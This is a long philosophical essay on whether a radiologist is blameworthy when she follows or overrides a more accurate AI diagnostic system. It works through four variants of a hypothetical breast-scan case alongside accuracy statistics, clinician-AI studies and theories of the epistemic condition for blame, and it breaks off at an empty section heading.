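# Epistemic conditions for moral responsibility when people act on recommendations from more capable AI systems

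## When a person acts on a better judge's recommendation

A person is morally responsible for an act, in the sense relevant here, when she is a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Most philosophers set two conditions on this. She must have had enough control over the act, and she must have been aware of certain things about it (or, on many views, she should have been). This awareness requirement, called the epistemic condition, becomes hard to apply when she acts on a recommendation from a source that judges better than she does. She may not know that the source is better, or she may know this but have no idea why it reached its verdict. AI systems have made the problem pressing, and many of the examples come from medicine. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), for instance, starts from systems that analyse X-rays, MRIs and CT scans and increasingly outperform human experts.

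In a hypothetical case, a radiologist named Ana has to decide whether a breast scan calls for a biopsy. Her hospital runs an AI system that reads the same scans and recommends for or against a biopsy. On this scan, its recommendation differs from her reading. She cannot inspect how the system reached its recommendation, and the decision is hers. She sends the patient home without a biopsy. The patient has cancer, which doctors find a year later, when it is harder to treat. Four variants of the case keep her act and the harm the same but change the other details. "Better judge" means that the system is right more often than Ana on scans of this kind.

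| Variant | Ana's own reading | The system's recommendation | Is the system the better judge? | What Ana believes about that | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No biopsy | Biopsy | Yes | She knows it is better | Overrides it |
| B | No biopsy | Biopsy | Yes | She has no idea of this | Overrides it |
| C | Biopsy | No biopsy | Yes | She knows it is better | Follows it |
| D | Biopsy | No biopsy | No | She wrongly believes it is better | Follows it |

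A and B differ only in what Ana knows. In C and D, she has the same confidence in the system and uses it in the same way, but her confidence is correct only in C.

The case is close to current practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the standard procedure, in which two readers assess each scan without AI. It measured interval cancers, which are found between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, and the rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). AI support therefore counted as no worse. But the trial did not test a system against a radiologist, so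 it does not establish what Ana knows in variant A. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) also warn, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. The system's superiority in A, B and C is therefore stipulated, and what would entitle a real radiologist to believe in it is a separate problem.

### What blame is, and what it is not

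Ana is responsible in more than one sense of the word. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four senses: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to have. Porter and colleagues suggest that something causes an outcome if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Ana's decision meets this test in all four variants. In C and D the system's recommendation does too, since without it she would have ordered the biopsy. But causing an outcome is not enough to make a person blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has caused the explosion but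 may still be blameless.

Legal liability has its own requirements. In common-law countries, a patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Because harm is required, the patient would have had no claim if Ana had overridden the system in variant A and turned out to be right, yet a colleague might still have criticised the risk Ana took. Verdict's *The Physician’s Conundrum* (2021) similarly contrasts the law, which may become involved only once a patient comes to harm, with morality, which depends less on consequences.

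Role-responsibility is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position, as when a hospital makes Ana responsible for the final decision on every scan. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* describes how people infer blame from such a role. Developers insist that their systems only inform clinicians, who remain the final decision-makers, and the default conclusion is that clinicians should bear responsibility for the outcomes. The article calls this position unbalanced and unjust. Porter and colleagues give a reason to agree. They argue that a role's duties must be ones the person can practically carry out, and that even then, having a duty does not settle whether she deserves blame when things go wrong.

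To be answerable for a harm is to owe others one's reasons. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener counts a person as answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The parents may ask the driver to account for himself, and he would wrong them by shrugging off the question, even if all he can truthfully say is that he took every care. By this standard, Ana owes her patient an account in all four variants. Kiener concedes that most philosophers do not recognise answerability without fault as a form of moral responsibility. But the notion is useful here because an injured patient may want both an explanation and someone to blame, and it lets us treat these separately. In variant C, Ana may owe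 an explanation and find it difficult to give, because she acted on a recommendation whose basis she could not see.

Blameworthiness requires more than any of these. If a person is blameworthy, it is fitting to feel resentment or indignation toward her, to demand an apology, and perhaps to punish her. According to Porter and colleagues, she is blameworthy for an outcome only if it is attributable to her as an exercise of her own voluntary agency and she fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another.

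### Control and awareness

On an ordinary reading, Ana meets the control condition every time, because nobody coerced her and she could have ordered the biopsy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Pozzi and colleagues cite, also protects her freedom to disagree with the machine by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output.

The variants differ on the epistemic condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) identifies four things a blameworthy agent plausibly has to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives open to her. In the entry's main example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and Mary falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he knew that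 he was pressing a button but not that he was starting a treadmill, and the second description is the one that matters for blame.

Ana's ignorance in variant B has the same structure. She knows that she is acting against a machine's recommendation but not that the machine is a better judge than she is. One could equally class this as ignorance of consequences, because the system's record should have shown her that a missed cancer was more likely than she thought. The classification has some bearing on the verdict. Philosophers usually require only that the consequences were reasonably foreseeable, but they sharply dispute whether a person must be aware that her act is wrong or only of the features that make it wrong. *Don't blame me* (2026), which applies these conditions to people who oversee AI, requires "sufficient understanding of the decision context" and argues that overseers need help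 understanding what a system can and cannot do.

The two conditions may not be fully separate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that some philosophers treat awareness as part of control, for example because control includes the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. In variant B, Ana was able to order a biopsy, but not on the grounds that the better judge recommended one, because she did not know there was a better judge in the room.

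Ignorance does not always excuse a person. If John's employer had given him a booklet about the equipment and he had threw it away unread, he may be to blame for not knowing what the button did, and through that for Mary's broken arm. Philosophers call this derivative blame. A person is directly blameworthy for an act when she meets all the conditions as she acts, and derivatively blameworthy when she fails one of them then but met it at some suitable earlier time. Following the blame back to that earlier time is called tracing. If the hospital had sent Ana a report on the system's accuracy and she had deleted it, variant B would start to resemble the booklet case. Whether it would then be as bad as variant A depends on what makes ignorance culpable.

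Blame for outcomes is usually derivative too. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio proposes that an agent who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for another thing it causes, if the relevant epistemic conditions hold. So any blame Ana bears for the late diagnosis has to derive from blame for the decision to send the patient home.

### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

That decision turned out badly in all four variants, but this does not show that it was a bad decision. Suppose the system clears a hundred patients whose scans look suspicious to Ana, one of them has cancer, and performing biopsies on all of them would do more harm than good. Sending each patient home is then reasonable, even though one of them will be harmed. Variant C could be that patient's case. The mistake is clear afterwards, but Ana could not have identified beforehand the one scan that she read more accurately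 than the system.

A decision can also be unreasonable without being blameworthy. *Epistemic Deference to AI* asks when it is *rational* to defer to a system that is more accurate than human authorities. A radiologist might answer that question wrongly through an honest error of reasoning, even though she cares a great deal about her patient and made an effort to find out what she could.

Outcomes nonetheless affect how people judge, which raises the problem of moral luck. Moral luck occurs when we rightly assess someone for something that depends in significant part on factors beyond her control. This conflicts with a principle most people find compelling, that we can be morally assessed only to the extent that what we are assessed for was under our control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the example of two otherwise conscientious drivers who forget to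 have their brakes checked. Both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in his path. Thomas Nagel called this resultant luck, and distinguished it from luck in one's circumstances, in one's character, and in the earlier causes of what one does. Similarly, two radiologists could override the same system for the same reasons when only one of the patients has cancer. A common response distinguishes what a person is to blame for from how much she is to blame. On this view, the unlucky radiologist is to blame for a late diagnosis and her colleague is not, though the two may be equally blameworthy. Resultant luck cannot explain any difference in blame among the four variants, because the harm is the same in each. Circumstantial luck might, since Ana may have been lucky or unlucky in whether anyone told her about the system's record.

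### Why the case is hard

In variant A, Ana knows that the system is right more often than she is on scans like this one. She cannot examine its reasoning, so she cannot point to a flaw in it. If she also has no information that the system lacked, overriding it exposes her patient to a greater risk that she cannot justify. *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* describes how a clinician who cannot assess an output on the spot comes under a moral obligation to comply, because she could not then justify the moral risk of refusing. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch, whose position Pozzi and colleagues criticise, also treat compliance as the default, since they allow that a practitioner's know-how may sometimes *excuse* her for departing from a superior system's advice.

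In variant C she has the same knowledge about the system and follows its recommendation. If that knowledge makes her blameworthy in A, it seems only fair that it should excuse her in C.

Together, though, these two verdicts have uncomfortable results. If Ana is blameworthy because she knows the system is better, and not knowing would excuse her, then a prudent radiologist will avoid looking up the system's record. If following a better judge always excuses, then her authority over the final decision is strange, because she can be blamed only when she uses it to depart from the recommendation. The excuse in variant C may also extend to variant D, since Ana believes the same thing about the system in both, even though in D she gives up a better judgment for a worse one. In practice, the excuse may not hold even in C. Porter and colleagues report the concern that a clinician who acts on an incorrect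 recommendation will bear all of the liability even though the system was at fault.

The weakest premise in the case against Ana in variant A is that she has no information of her own. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A fictional system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the physician prefers close monitoring, partly because the patient is stable and has told her about bad experiences with the drugs. The physician has evidence that the system may be unable to process. The example shows that a better average record need not settle a particular case. It does not show that a doctor may set aside a clearly superior system, because the imagined system only matches clinicians in performance. Reading a scan leaves Ana less room for evidence of her own than choosing a treatment would, but she may have examined the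 patient or know that the image is poor.

Ana also can't always hand the decision to someone else, and eventually she has to make it herself. The ethicists Kempt and Nagel propose that a second physician should step in whenever a doctor and a diagnostic system disagree. Verdict points out that a colleague is not always available and may be biased for or against the system. Pozzi and colleagues add that treatment may not be able to wait and that the second physician may only produce a third opinion.

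What Ana deserves for following or overriding the system depends on three questions. The first is whether she must know that the system is better before overriding it can make her blameworthy, or whether it is enough that she could and should have found out. The second is what changes if she has committed herself in advance. She might have resolved or promised to follow the system on a certain class of scans without weighing each one, or the hospital might have made it a rule. Overriding would then break a commitment as well as run a risk, while the blame for a harmful act of following might belong to the earlier choice to commit. The third is whether these judgments really depend on knowledge. Ana might override the system in variant A out of vanity or out of worry for her patient, with the same knowledge either way, and an account that bases blame on intention will treat the two cases differently.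 On an account that bases blame on control, what matters is how far she could steer what happened. Such an account has to allow that perhaps nobody could, in which case the harm seems to call for blame but no one qualifies for it.

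## What it is to know that a system is more capable

The case against Ana in variant A depends on her knowing that the system is the better judge. But "the system outperforms her" can mean at least four things, and she could know one without knowing the others.

The weakest claim is that the system is better on average, meaning that it is right more often than Ana over all the scans it reads. A narrower claim is that it is better on this kind of scan, such as scans of unusually dense tissue. That may be false even if the first claim is true, because a system can be better on average by doing well on common cases and still do worse than her on rare ones. A still narrower claim is that the system is more likely to be right about this patient, given what only Ana knows about, such as a lump she has felt or an old scar that looks like a tumour on the image. Finally, the system might do better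 alone than with Ana, in which case patients would on the whole be better off if she never overrode it. This doesn't follow from its being better on average, because a weaker judge can improve on a stronger one if she catches enough of its mistakes.

Comparative reliability, which is how often the system is right compared with the person, therefore depends on the class of cases. A figure that doesn't specify the class can mislead badly.

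### When the two disagree

Suppose that each scan has one right answer, biopsy or no biopsy, and that the system gives it 90% of the time and Ana 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system is equally likely to be wrong on the scans Ana gets right and the scans she gets wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The system is right and Ana wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of all scans, while Ana is right and the system wrong on 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. They therefore disagree on 26% of scans, and the system is right in 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, of those cases. If the two averages are all Ana knows, she should go with the system's answer when they disagree, although it will be wrong nearly a third of the time.

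Now suppose that she feels confident about 40% of her readings, and that she is right on 95% of those and 70% of the rest, so her average is still 80%. The system is right on 90% of the scans in both groups.

| Class of scans | Ana is right | System is right | They disagree | System is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 80% | 90% | 26% | 69% |
| Ana is confident | 95% | 90% | 14% | 32% |
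| Ana is not confident | 70% | 90% | 34% | 79% |

When Ana is confident, the system is right in only about 32% of their disagreements (0.045/0.14), although its average is still ten points above hers. So its higher average doesn't show that it is more likely to be right about a particular scan. With two possible answers, whoever is right more often on a class of scans is also more likely to be right when they disagree about a scan from that class. Ana therefore needs to work out which class the scan in front of her belongs to.

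The example also shows how Ana and the system together can be more accurate than either alone. If Ana follows the system only when she is unsure, she is right on 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 92% of scans, compared with 90% for the system alone.

These figures depend on the system doing no better on the scans Ana is confident about than on the others. That is doubtful, because those scans are probably the easy ones and may be easy for the system too. If the system is right on 97% of them, it is right in 63% of the disagreements, and her confidence no longer justifies an override. Ana therefore needs to know both how accurate she is when she feels sure and how accurate the system is on the same scans.

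Independence is also doubtful, since two readers of one image may both miss the same faint tumour. If errors were independent, Ana and the system would both be wrong on 2% of all scans. Suppose instead that they are both wrong on 6%. Ana alone is then wrong on 14% and the system alone on 4%, so they disagree less often (on 18% of scans) and the system is right in 78% of the disagreements. On the scans Ana is confident about, correlation favours her. If both are wrong on 3% of those scans instead of 0.5%, the system is right in only 22% of the disagreements. Positively correlated errors thus make the more accurate reader of a given class of scans more likely to be right in a disagreement. They also make agreement less reassuring. When Ana and the system agree on a scan, the chance that both are wrong is about 3% with independent errors and about 7% in the first correlated example.

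What Ana should do depends on both who is probably right and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. In variants A and B, the system recommends a biopsy. Even if there is only a 32% chance that it is right, sending the patient home looks unwise, because a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. In C and D, the suspicion is Ana's and following the system risks missing a cancer, so she needs stronger grounds for dropping her own suspicion than for acting on the system's.

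*Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra's thesis on whether doctors can use AI responsibly without understanding its reasoning, suggests a way to account for the direction of the disagreement. It uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Ana starts with her own estimate that the patient has cancer and updates it using the system's sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). If the sensitivity is 87% and the specificity is 92.5%, a flagged scan raises an estimate of 5% to about 38%. A cleared scan lowers an estimate of 50% to about 12%, which may still be enough to justify a biopsy. The method treats the system's verdict as further evidence to weigh, which some philosophers reject when the source is superior. It also assumes that the system's error rates are the same whatever Ana has concluded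 from the scan. If the same shadow misled both her and the system, she would be counting it twice.

Comparing the accuracy of a system and a person requires a settled right answer. A biopsy eventually shows whether a patient had cancer, but Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is less applicable to treatment recommendations, and that a doctor and a system may both be wrong or both be partly right.

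### Evidence without seeing inside

Ana cannot inspect the system's reasoning, so she needs other evidence of how capable it is. Mishra borrows the philosopher David Christensen's distinction between sources that are as accurate as we are and sources that reason as well as we do. The quality of an opaque system's reasoning is hard to judge, but anyone can compare its verdicts with what turned out to be true.

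*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma 2021) argues that evidence of this sort is enough to justify trusting a system's results. On this view, called computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a result because it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if no one can follow the process. A reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been right so far by luck. A system that is right 80% of the time will get ten scans in a row right about one time in nine, so Ana learns very little from a good first week.

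Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks a system's output against known solutions, and validation checks it against experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which tests whether results reflect core features of the model or are artefacts of how someone built it.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
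- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgment of people who know the field.

The obvious place for Ana to start is a validation study, but the size of the system's lead can depend heavily on the comparison. Mishra reports a 2019 meta-analysis of medical imaging studies in which pooled sensitivity was 88.6% for the systems and 79.4% for human practitioners. Among studies that tested both on the same sample, the systems' figure was lower, at 85.7%. When the analysis compared the best system with the best human result in each study, the averages were nearly equal, at 87% and 86.4%. Systems have improved since, so these numbers don't measure how well they perform now, but they do show why Ana should ask whom the system beat and on which patients. Most studies at the time used existing data, and few tested a system on patients from another region and another period.

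The history of implementations has to be partly local. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatment, whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Ana's hospital can keep its own record, but the feedback will be uneven. If she orders a biopsy, she learns within days or weeks whether the patient has cancer. If she and the system both clear the patient, any mistake will be discovered only if a tumour shows up later.

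Ana would learn more about an individual scan if the system gave a well-calibrated confidence for each one. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 70% of the scans where its confidence is 70%. A system that is right on 90% of scans overall may be almost certain on some and close to guessing on others. Suppose Ana is right on 95% of the scans where she is confident, and she confidently disagrees with the system about one. If the system's calibrated confidence is 99%, the probability that it is right is 84%. If its confidence is 60%, that probability falls to 7%. These figures again assume independent errors, and someone must have checked the system's calibration on patients like hers.

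Ana needs to check her own feeling of certainty in the same way, especially once she has seen the recommendation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked people difficult questions about visual details in films and gave some of them access to AI advice that was almost always wrong. In one of the five experiments, with 812 participants and no money at stake for this comparison, the share of correct answers was 28% without the advice and 10% with it. Average confidence was 29.6 without it and 75.9 with it. The task was very different from radiology, and the researchers chose questions on which the AI would fail, but the experiment shows that confidence can rise while accuracy falls. If Ana wants to use her confidence as evidence, she should record it before she looks at the system's answer and know how often she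 has been right at that level of confidence.

### The demand for an explanation

Many doctors and philosophers think that a good record is not enough to justify relying on a system. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two positions. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she also gets an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced that output.

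Defenders of the Validation View point out that doctors prescribe some drugs on the strength of randomised trials, although nobody fully understands how those drugs work. They also doubt that the available explanations of AI outputs explain much. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. It shows Ana where to look but not what the system responded to there, and she is likely to assume it was whatever she would have noticed herself. Holm calls this the interpretability gap. Explanations built after the fact may also fail to give the actual basis of the output. Durán and Jongsma argue that this leads to a regress, because if a second algorithm explains the first, we need a reason to trust the second, which is usually opaque as well. They nevertheless accept transparency as one more indicator of reliability.

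Holm replies that an explanation can be useful without being completely faithful. The ideal gas law, for example, simplifies how gases behave but still helps us understand them. His main argument is about patients, and he takes an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate but not why it ranks this treatment above the alternatives, which she needs to know to share in the decision. Holm allows that validated accuracy may be enough in some other cases.

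This argument supports a duty to give patients reasons, but it does not show that Ana needs an explanation to know that the system is better. A long, relevant and local record could give her that knowledge. An explanation might still help with the individual scan. If a heat map highlighted a label in the corner of the image instead of any tissue, Ana would have a reason, which average accuracy could not give her, to distrust this verdict.

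A doctor can know that a result is trustworthy without knowing how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first.

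### People alone, AI alone and the two together

Researchers can measure whether a system does better alone than with a doctor. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited, rated whether the passages supported that answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

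CORA did better still on its own. The study's counts imply that it was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its every answer. In 94% of decisions, at least one of the physician's first answer and CORA's was right, so physicians who always knew which to believe would have beaten CORA. In practice, physicians who were wrong when CORA was right switched to its answer 64.3% of the time, and those who were right when CORA was wrong kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

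The counts are also a real example of correlated errors. Both were wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 if their errors had been independent. When exactly one was right, it was CORA in 171 of 219 decisions (78%), compared with 74% under independence.

The citations bear on the demand for explanations, even though a cited passage does not explain how the system works. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations experimentally, but the result suggests that displayed reasons can make a wrong answer harder to resist. The physicians also worked from written vignettes and had no patient to examine, so the study does not show how much they would have gained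 from information the system lacked.

A second trial, reported in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, later expanded), used open-ended cases. In it, 101 generalist physicians in the United States each wrote management plans for six cases based on real requests for specialist advice. They could use only conventional resources for two cases, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the other two. Plans scored higher when they included actions that specialists considered appropriate and lower when they included harmful ones, with more weight on severe errors. Physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but still scored below leading models working alone. Many left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would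 have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Wu and colleagues found that their automated grader often marked an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it. They also suggest that generalists may not see some counselling and follow-up as part of the task. A physician who writes a terse plan could therefore seem to have worse judgment than she does.

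Other recent results vary with the task. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that individual physicians who began with a wrong diagnosis corrected it with AI help in 35.4% to 47.2% of cases. In the trial behind *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model alone was 97.7% accurate, and a right diagnosis became wrong after AI assistance in only 0.6% of assisted readings. Because the model erred on only 2.3% of cases, doctors rarely saw a wrong answer from it, so the 0.6% figure is little evidence of how well they resist one.

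So a system can do better alone than doctors do with it now, but not better than the same doctors could do with it. If the system does better alone, Ana has reason to be suspicious of her overrides in general, and strong reason not to override it whenever she feels like it. She has less reason to distrust a rare override on a type of scan where she has a better record than the system, because a study that pools all overrides doesn't measure how those turn out separately.

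### Accuracy and expertise

Some philosophers object to calling an AI system a better judge, however accurate it is. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so a system's accuracy does not make it an expert that people are obliged to rely on. In their view, the proper candidate for expertise is the hybrid of a person and a system that she has successfully made part of her own thinking. A summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* adds that AI can hold at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

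One reply is that Ana has to decide what to do about a patient, so she needs to know how likely each answer is to be right. A thermometer doesn't understand fever, but a doctor would be wrong to ignore a reliable one for that reason. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, make a related point against Boisseau, who rejects the analogy between AI and human experts. They say the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI may be a new case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. *Epistemic Deference to AI* likewise bases the authority of some systems on their demonstrated reliability and superiority.

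The reply succeeds as far as action is concerned, but Ana can still learn something from the objection. A person who understands breast cancer may notice that a scan is strange and that her usual methods don't apply to it. If a system has no such understanding, its record on ordinary scans is weaker evidence of how it will do on strange ones, and Ana should expect its failures to cluster among the strange ones. Understanding then matters as evidence of reliability on particular kinds of case. Reliability is also the test for the hybrid of Ana and the system, which deserves more trust than the system alone only if it is right more often. In the two trials, physicians working with a system were not, on average, right more often than the system alone.

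## Whether blame requires awareness that the system is better

To know that the system is more likely than she is to be right about a particular scan, Ana would need her own record and the system's on scans of that kind, and some idea of how often they make the same mistakes. Few radiologists have all this information, so if blame for overriding a more reliable system required it, hardly anyone could be blamed.

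### Where the system's superiority fits

On the usual view, a person is blameworthy only if she was aware of her act, its moral significance, its consequences and her alternatives. The fact that the system is the better judge concerns a source of advice, not any of these four things. It bears on blame only because Ana could use it to work out something about them.

In variant B, Ana does not know that the system is better, so she does not know that her act is "going against a better judge". But that description does not by itself make an act blameworthy. If the system also recommended an order for reading the morning's scans, and the order made no difference to any patient, Ana could ignore its better judgment without wronging anyone. The relevant description is "sending home a patient who may well have cancer", and a better judge's recommendation of a biopsy is evidence that this description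 applies.

Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee the consequences. Some require her to believe that an event of exactly the kind that occurred might result, while others require only that she believe someone might come to harm. Ana meets both requirements even in variant B, because every radiologist knows that a patient she sends home might have cancer, and a late diagnosis is the harm she has in mind. Variants A and B differ in how likely she thinks that harm is.

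Suppose her own reading leaves her with an estimate of 5%. If she knows the system is as good as the one in Mishra's example, its recommendation should raise her estimate to about 38%. If in variant B she thinks the recommendation is noise, her estimate stays at 5%.

Even a system worse than Ana could have such an effect. One that caught only 60% of cancers and cleared only 80% of healthy patients would perform poorly for a radiologist, but its recommendation would still raise her estimate to about 14%, which may be enough to justify a biopsy. If Ana knew this and ignored the warning, being the better reader would be a weak defence. Whether the system is better than Ana matters more in C and D, where she suspects cancer and the system recommends against a biopsy. If her initial estimate is 50%, the good system's all-clear lowers it to about 12%, while the poor system's lowers it only to about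 33%.

The remaining non-moral requirement is awareness of alternatives. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that we can blame people only if they believed they had alternatives and understood the significance of those alternatives. Ana knows in all four variants that she could order a biopsy, but in B she doesn't know that it is much safer.

Carolina Sartorio denies that this is a real requirement. In a case the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Jones is about to shoot Smith out of revenge when he discovers that a neuroscientist will make him shoot if he falters. If the discovery has no effect on his reasons and he shoots, Sartorio thinks he may still be blameworthy, although he believed he had no alternative. Her critics might doubt that such a discovery could have no effect on his reasons. A radiologist would be in a similar position if she wrongly believed the clinic had no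 biopsy appointments left, but would have sent the patient home anyway because she wanted to leave early. Ana never believes that she has no alternative, so her case does not depend on whether Sartorio is right.

In variant A, then, Ana is aware of a serious risk and of a safer option. In variant B she is aware of neither, so anyone who thinks direct blame requires awareness will conclude that she isn't directly blameworthy. Whether she acted wrongly is a separate question. Some philosophers think ignorance affects what a person ought to do, so Ana may have done what she should have, given what she had to go on. Others think it affects only how we should judge her for doing the wrong thing. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that it affects both.

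### Awareness that an act is wrong and awareness of what makes it wrong

Moral significance is the most disputed item. In one version of variant A, Ana believes a good doctor always acts on her own reading. She knows that the system is right more often and that a biopsy would be safer for the patient, but she thinks she is doing the right thing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of awareness Ana might need to be blameworthy. A person has *de dicto* awareness if she believes that her act is wrong. She has *de re* awareness if she believes that it has the features that make it wrong, such as exposing someone to needless danger, whether or not she thinks those features make it wrong. Ana has only *de re* awareness. Zimmerman, Ishtiyaque Haji and Gideon Rosen have all defended the *de dicto* requirement, which excuses Ana unless she is to blame for her mistaken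 moral beliefs. Matthew Talbert and others require only *de re* awareness, so they can blame her for the act even if she is not to blame for those beliefs.

The main argument for the stricter requirement is about fairness. Rosen thinks it is unfair to blame someone who, through no fault of her own, sees no compelling moral reason against what she is doing. Talbert replies that it is not unfair to blame a person who harms us deliberately and in full knowledge of the facts, even if we could not have expected her to see that it was wrong. Talbert's critics answer that people deserve blame only when it was reasonable to expect better of them. The underlying disagreement is about whether blame responds to a person's regard for others or to her opportunity to do better.

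A person can also be aware of what makes an act right without being aware that it is right. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes it is wrong to "steal" from Jim's owner. Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he could not say so. Paulina Sliwa doubts this because she thinks we praise people for doing the right thing intentionally, which requires moral knowledge. Zimmerman thinks Huck is blameworthy. A radiologist would be in Huck's position if she thought it cowardly to defer to a machine but did so anyway because she could not stop worrying about the patient.

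This makes no difference in variant B, where Ana is ignorant of a fact and so lacks both kinds of awareness. It matters in variant A if she has an unusual view of her duties. "I knew it was riskier for her, but I don't take orders from machines" sounds like a confession rather than an excuse, which favours the *de re* requirement. The excuse sounds better if her teachers had repeatedly told her that independent judgment always protects patients. But then she may also doubt that a biopsy would be safer for this patient, in which case her ignorance is not purely moral.

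### Knowledge, true belief and false belief

Variant A stipulates that Ana *knows* the system is better. A case of Rosen's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that she could be just as blameworthy without knowing it. Dorfman buys what he takes to be arsenic and puts it in his wife's tea. It is arsenic, and she dies, but the chemist who sold it to him is a famous liar who has often passed off sugar as arsenic to would-be poisoners. Dorfman was not justified in believing the chemist, so he did not know that he was poisoning the tea, but he is no less blameworthy for that.

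Ana could be in a similar position. A sales representative with a reputation for exaggerating tells her that the system beats every radiologist in the department. She believes him, and he happens to be right. She overrides the system anyway because she wants to go home. She doesn't know that the system is better, but she correctly believes that she is leaving her patient in serious danger.

Many philosophers conclude that true belief is enough. Some, such as Carl Ginet and Kevin Timpe, require a reasonable or justified belief. Dorfman would have had such a belief only if the case were different, for instance if he had never heard about the chemist's reputation. Haji and Zimmerman require only that a person believe she is doing wrong, even if that belief is false.

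In variant D, Ana follows the system because she wrongly believes that it is the better judge. None of these accounts makes her directly blameworthy, because she thinks she is doing what is best for the patient and does not believe that she is doing wrong or taking an undue risk. The justified-belief account requires such a belief to be justified before someone can be blamed, but it does not make Ana directly blameworthy because her belief in the system is unjustified. If she trusted the system on the sales representative's word, we would want to criticise her for not checking, and any blame for the missed cancer would derive from that failure. She can't appeal to Dorfman's case to show that a belief based on poor evidence can excuse her, because it shows only that poor evidence does not help a person whose belief counts against her.

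The accounts disagree about a case in which Ana has the false belief from variant D but overrides the system. The system recommends a biopsy, and she thinks it is a much better judge than she is, but she sends the patient home because she hates being corrected by a machine. In fact the system is close to useless, her own reading was sound, and the patient is healthy. Someone who requires a true belief cannot blame her for taking an undue risk, because there was none. Haji and Zimmerman can, and Zimmerman accepts that a person may be blameworthy for doing something morally right. Blaming her seems the better verdict, because she was willing to risk a patient's health to protect her pride, although there is no harm to blame her for.

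### Beliefs that do not come to mind

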